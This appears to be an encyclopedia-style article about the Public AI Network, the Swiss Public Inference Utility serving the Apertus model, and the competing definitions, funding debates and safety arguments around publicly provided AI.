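A separate organisation in Switzerland, a cooperative called the Swiss Public Inference Utility (SPIU), took up the idea. By 21 February 2026, Sanders and Schneier had reported its founding and said it would work with the Swiss AI Initiative. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, told them that maintaining a model for public use involves many tasks that don't earn researchers publications or credit towards tenure. A cooperative could give that work to dedicated staff.

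In meeting notes from November 2025, stored on Hugging Face, members of the Swiss group describe the Utility's system for collecting data from users as a more sophisticated way to gather feedback, and they link to a conversation on the Utility's chat page. The group borrowed ideas and a name, but there is no sign that Metagov or the network owns or controls the cooperative.

The library pilot, "Building Public AI with Libraries", is more closely tied to Metagov. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists it among Metagov's projects, alongside the Utility. The network had long compared public AI to libraries before the pilot involved them in the work.

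EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes Alpha Chat, Current AI's own experimental chatbot, which contributors from the open-source community helped to build in seven weeks. Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of open-weight models. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person, shows how much time and energy the user has spent, and lets people delete all their data with one click. It is the first step in a twelve-month effort to make an easy-to-use product entirely from open-source parts. Current AI aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for its wider programme.

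Tan has senior roles in two organisations that let the public chat with Apertus. EPFL does not mention the Utility or say how the two services will divide the work. Current AI has far more money, so it could become the Utility's main supporter or make it unnecessary.

### Activity in late 2026

The Utility's home page, Public AI's *Try Apertus*, still offered the Swiss model in June 2026. In November, Tan spoke at an online workshop for public servants, moderated by Cominassi. InnovateUS's *What is Public and Democratic AI and Why it Matters* listed Tan as CTO of "Current AI & Public AI". David Eaves and Ganesh Sitaraman, who had both spoken in the network's first seminar series, took part in an earlier series of these workshops in March and April. Beth Noveck, who had spoken at the launch, moderated that earlier series.

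The network was also still active under its own name. It and Metagov hosted the 2026 Protopian Prize, a contest for fiction about people working towards better futures, with a separate category for public AI. According to Reletter's listing of Metagov's newsletter, *Metagov News*, Tomasz Grzegorczyk's "The Wrong Person to Ask" won the public AI prize. Metagov was publishing the winning stories that autumn, and Tan was still one of the newsletter's authors.

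## What the network says it is for and what it means by public AI

The Public AI Network wants governments and other public institutions to build and provide AI, and its website lists four aims that support this goal. People from the network have defined public AI in three papers, from 2023, 2024 and 2026. The definitions differ mainly on whether a body outside the state may provide it.

### The network's four aims

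The Public AI Network's first aim, according to its website in early 2025, is to make "public capacity-building" part of the conversation about AI design, policy and funding. Members pursue this mostly by making the case to officials. According to Public Knowledge's *Public AI Letter on National AI Action Plan*, members from at least six organisations, including Metagov, Aspen Digital and Simon Fraser University, answered the US government's request for comments on the National AI Action Plan. They recommended that the government focus on physical and digital infrastructure for public AI.

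The second aim is to make public AI easier to build by coordinating machine learning research on problems that a public provider would face. The 2023 paper lists several. For example, retraining a whole model to remove one improper piece of data may be too expensive, so Vincent and colleagues wanted cheaper ways to edit it out. They also asked how a public service could offer a cheaper, reduced version of itself without becoming unsafe, and which statistics a public body should publish about a model if it keeps the weights private.

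The third aim is to support policymakers and technical teams trying to put public AI into practice. To do this, members who have already built or run something share what they know through the network's Slack and seminars.

The fourth aim is to "organize the movement for public AI". The Civic Tech Field Guide's May 2024 entry lists the other three aims but not this one, so the network probably added it later. By early 2025 the movement had grown, and Mozilla and a policy group at Vanderbilt University had published their own proposals for public AI. Newcomers could contribute in small ways, by adding an event to the network's website or answering a recruitment notice there. More committed members choose a part of the work. Aspen Digital's staff, for instance, chose public accountability and started a project in which communities help define the benchmarks, or standard tests, that AI developers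 try to do well on.

None of the four aims is to run an AI system, which is the Inference Utility's job.

### Why regulation would not be enough

The Public AI Network's white paper begins with the concentration of the AI market. The high costs of computing, data, legal compliance and specialist staff keep newcomers out, and the companies with the most users also get the most feedback for improving their systems. The network expects these companies to keep prices low until people depend on them, then raise prices or cut quality. It says social media, search engines and app stores followed the same pattern.

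The network doubts that regulation, the usual remedy, will be enough. AI changes faster than legislators can write rules, and a company may leave a market instead of complying. The network cites Meta, which withheld one of its Llama models from the European Union. Even effective rules mostly restrict what companies do. The network writes that regulation may let societies "press on the brakes" but does not let citizens steer. For example, a law can forbid the sale of an untested medical chatbot, but it won't cause anyone to build a good one for people who cannot pay.

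The argument goes a little too far, because rules can also require companies to act. American telephone companies have to help pay for service in remote areas under a universal-service policy that the network cites as a model of access. The point about companies leaving is stronger, because a government can only impose duties on a company that wants to stay, and it would be better able to insist on them if the public had another service to turn to.

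Vincent and colleagues had given a different reason in 2023. They called public AI an "alternative to regulation" in their title but also presented it as a complement. They argued that officials who build and run AI gain practical experience they would not get from writing rules, which makes them better regulators. Citizens could also influence a public system directly, for example through a hearing or a vote. Tan, Vincent and colleagues likewise call regulation essential but not sufficient in *Position*, a 2026 paper for the ICML machine-learning conference.

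### Three types of project

The Public AI Network sorts public AI projects into three types. One type, the horizontal platform, provides a single component of AI, such as computing power, data or a model, for others to build on. The network's examples include the National AI Research Resource for computing and Singapore's SEA-LION for models. In 2024 the network knew of no public equivalent to the expert datasets that companies buy or make for themselves.

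Vertical platforms combine the ingredients into a finished service for the public. The network compares them to the US Postal Service and the BBC, and calls them public utilities. It listed none in 2024, a year before the Inference Utility opened. It acknowledged that a vertical platform might cost as much to start as a traditional utility, but thought that existing horizontal platforms and open-source software would reduce that cost. A vertical platform could also earn money from its users.

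New public goods are for problems that companies neglect because they see no profit, face legal risks or cannot coordinate. The network's suggestions include a public medical adviser, a tutor and a forecaster for very local weather. The network also hopes that parts of such projects will find other uses, just as ARPANET, a US government research network, produced technology that the internet still relies on.

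### What happened with GPT-SW3

The Swedish language model GPT-SW3 shows why the network wants more than the horizontal kind. According to Tan and colleagues, its developers first trained it because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Scandinavian languages. They relied mainly on granted time on public supercomputers. One of them, Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden, described the project at a network seminar and later co-wrote the 2026 paper.

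Citing his talk, the Public AI Network explains in its white paper that a public team without public computers for inference can only make its model available by releasing the weights. Hosting companies can then run the model and keep what they charge for the answers, while the team still depends on outside money to maintain the model or train the next one. Tan and colleagues add that the host gets the usage data the developers would need to improve the model.

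The Public AI Network compares an open model to a library that lends every book for free but has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide to find anything. In practice, only people who pay the guide can read the books. The network proposes to fund the guide as well, meaning the computers and staff that answer requests. The money might come from fees that just cover costs, from subsidies, or from higher prices for more capable versions.

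### Three definitions of public AI

The 2023 definition is the strictest about who provides the AI. Vincent and colleagues define public AI as publicly accessible models "funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies". Later in the paper they relax this slightly to "publicly funded and/or provisioned", but they still require public bodies to govern the models. These bodies may hire contractors, work with nonprofits or use a model that a company developed.

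In the white paper, the Public AI Network replaced this with three features and called all of them essential:

- **Public access:** everyone can use the important capabilities, for free or at cost. Publishing the code may not achieve this, because people can also face barriers of language, money or location.
- **Public accountability:** the public has ultimate control, whether through a regulator, a public institution or a citizens' assembly.
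- **Permanent public goods:** the system has lasting funding, and no private owner can later enclose it.

The network says public ownership used to be the simple way to secure permanence but may not be feasible everywhere. It would also accept philanthropic money, public-private partnerships or a company in which a representative group of citizens makes the decisions, as long as the public keeps control. The network wanted a broad coalition and wrote in a footnote that it hoped the word "public" could be "vague but exciting".

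Tan and colleagues list four principles. Public support means public money for inference and data as well as for the first round of training. Public access means that everyone can use, adapt and build with competitive models. Public accountability means that the institutions hosting the models, including universities and nonprofits, must answer to the public. Private commitments are promises about openness, safety and community control that governments should encourage or require companies to make. Permanence is no longer a separate requirement, although Tan and colleagues still want the models to be sustainable.

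These four principles describe a whole system of institutions, so they are harder to apply to a single model than the earlier definitions. Even so, three cases bring out the differences:

| Case | 2023 paper | White paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned model closed to citizens | No | No | No |
| Company's open-weight model | No | No | Not by itself, but it can be part of public AI |
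| Publicly funded model served by a nonprofit | Only if public bodies govern it | Yes, if public control and funding are secure | Yes |

All three definitions require public access, so a state-owned model that citizens cannot use, such as a tax office's internal model, would not be public AI. But the network still listed AuroraGPT, the American laboratory model that the public could not yet use, in an appendix on public AI around the world.

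An open-weight model from a company does not meet the 2023 definition because no public body funds, provides or governs it. It does not meet the white paper's definition either, because the company keeps control and can stop releasing new versions. The Public AI Network lists Meta's Llama as private. Tan and colleagues also criticise Llama, whose licence Meta can revoke. But they give a role to companies that make suitable commitments, and they want public funding for running open models in general, which they note would benefit companies such as Meta.

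The definitions differ most on the third case, which describes the Inference Utility's service for the Swiss model Apertus. Under the 2023 definition, a service governed by a private nonprofit doesn't qualify, even if the model is publicly funded. The white paper would allow a nonprofit, but the Utility may not meet its permanence criterion because it depends on donated computing. Tan and colleagues present the Utility as an example of public AI. Tan and Joseph Low, two of the eight authors, help to run it, so they had an interest in a definition that includes nonprofits. Tan and colleagues also don't explain how a nonprofit answers to the public, which cannot vote out its board.

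By November 2026, some descriptions were even looser. In an advertisement for a workshop with Tan, InnovateUS summarized public and democratic AI as more public involvement, transparency and accountability, and open infrastructure that no single vendor controls. The summary did not include public money or public ownership.

### The Bertelsmann and Vanderbilt accounts

Two reports from May 2025 differ on ownership. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) wrote one of them, *Public AI*, for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They ask whether a system is open to the public, serves public goals and is under public control. Like the white paper, the report does not require state ownership.

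Sieker and colleagues then grade projects on six levels. The lowest level includes PyTorch, an open software library that Meta created. Level five includes the Allen Institute's OLMo, which is fully open but depended on Google's computers. The highest includes Spain's ALIA, which has public data, models and computing. They credit open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek for letting others build on them, but consider them only partly public because the companies reveal too little about their training. This scale is more useful to an official than a yes-or-no test because it shows what a project would have to change to become more public.

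In Vanderbilt's account, *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) count only government efforts to develop AI infrastructure as public AI. They take infrastructure to include chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They exclude open-source projects that have no government backing, but include applications that governments make for their own operations, which would cover a tax office's internal model. They also include computing that a government obtains from companies, such as the resources that Amazon and OpenAI donated to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. Their definition is good for comparing what governments do, but a programme can meet it without giving the public any access or control.

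### Would people use a public model?

The most practical objection, which Vincent and colleagues raised themselves, is that a public system much worse than the private ones could become irrelevant. They replied that even an unpopular system could give officials experience, help scientists and contribute to common standards. But a government could probably get these benefits from a much smaller research project.

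Tan and colleagues respond to a related objection, that companies already offer good AI cheaply or for free, by noting that companies can withdraw what they offer. Alibaba, for example, ended free access to its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026. This is a good reason to want an alternative, but people may still ignore one until they need it.

The same paper reports that in late January 2026, one small Llama model had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Among noncommercial models, Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000 and a version of OLMo had 170,000. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that noncommercial developers need more public support. They point to the nonprofit LAION, which used public supercomputers and whose CLAP model had 14 million monthly downloads. But CLAP, which links sounds to text, is mainly a tool for developers, so its success is weak evidence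 that a public chatbot could draw users from ChatGPT.

A public option can only set a floor for price and quality if it is good enough that people would be willing to switch to it. The Utility's Swiss model is well behind the leading companies' models, so it probably puts little pressure on those companies for demanding work.

### Cost and waste

A rival system would be expensive, and the network does not estimate the total. Sitaraman and Parek support public options but say these need large, sustained government investment in staff and technology. The first stage of Britain's public AI computing programme alone involved £500 million for supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. Small countries also have trouble assembling enough computing power. European teams produced many separate national models, and Tan and colleagues concede that this spread public computing so thinly that nobody had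 enough to build a leading one.

They reply that governments need not take money from other priorities. Governments already buy AI products and services, and could spend some of that money in ways that better serve the public. In the white paper, the network similarly suggests funding public systems instead of paying for licences to private ones. This would help with running costs, but a government would have to pay for both while it built the public system. Pooling money seems more promising. Twenty European institutions are developing models together in OpenEuroLLM, with more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers. However, Tan and colleagues describe Europe's models so far as unremarkable in quality.

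Governments have also wasted a lot of money on technology, and companies can capture public projects. Tan and colleagues call this a valid concern but point to successes such as GPS, the internet and the physics laboratory CERN. These examples show that public bodies can develop important technology, but they give little indication of how often such projects fail. Publicly funded projects can also be cut. Sitaraman and Parek note that Britain cut computing projects after its 2024 election.

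### Does public money bring public control?

The objection about control comes from people close to the network. Luca Cominassi of Metagov and Marco Bani wrote in November 2026 that taxpayers can fund a model that is still closed, impossible to audit and shaped by whoever built it. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, they separate three questions: who pays, who has control and who decides what the AI is for. They use Spain's ALIA to answer only the first. It shows public investment can produce open models in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician, but someone still has to decide what those models should do.

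The white paper's requirement of accountability is meant to prevent this, but the Public AI Network suggests many possible arrangements, from regulators to citizens' assemblies, without choosing one or explaining who would win if citizens and engineers disagreed. Tan and colleagues are more specific about inspection. Governments could make access for auditors a condition of funding and require developers to keep numbered versions of a model, so that auditors know which one they are testing. This would help the public find out what a model does, but would not by itself give them the power to change it.

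### Misuse and the safety of open models

People with bad intentions can also use AI that is offered to everyone. Vincent and colleagues worried about persuasive misinformation, dangerous substances and attacks on computer systems. They described two ways to limit misuse: monitor how people use a model, or govern how developers create it. They said public AI emphasises the second, partly because monitoring is difficult when people run models on their own devices. They also accepted that full transparency could conflict with safety, and suggested revealing more about some models than about others.

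In its white paper, the Public AI Network says public developers could decide not to build harmful features and could add guardrails against disinformation. It also expects companies to cut safety work when money is short, whereas a public body would have safety among its duties. But a public body could also face budget cuts.

Tan and colleagues write that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Many are research products, and volunteers and underfunded organisations cannot keep paying for monitoring after release or for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers also make important safety decisions when they choose the training data, before outsiders see the weights. Without that data, outsiders cannot properly check developers' safety claims. Public funding could pay for the testing and for publishing the data.

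A public AI service that let people download its model could not stop them from altering it. Sieker and colleagues mention that the company Perplexity released an "un-censored" version of DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity removed political censorship, but others could use similar methods to remove safeguards. A service that kept its model on its own servers could filter dangerous requests, but nobody else could run the model if the service closed.
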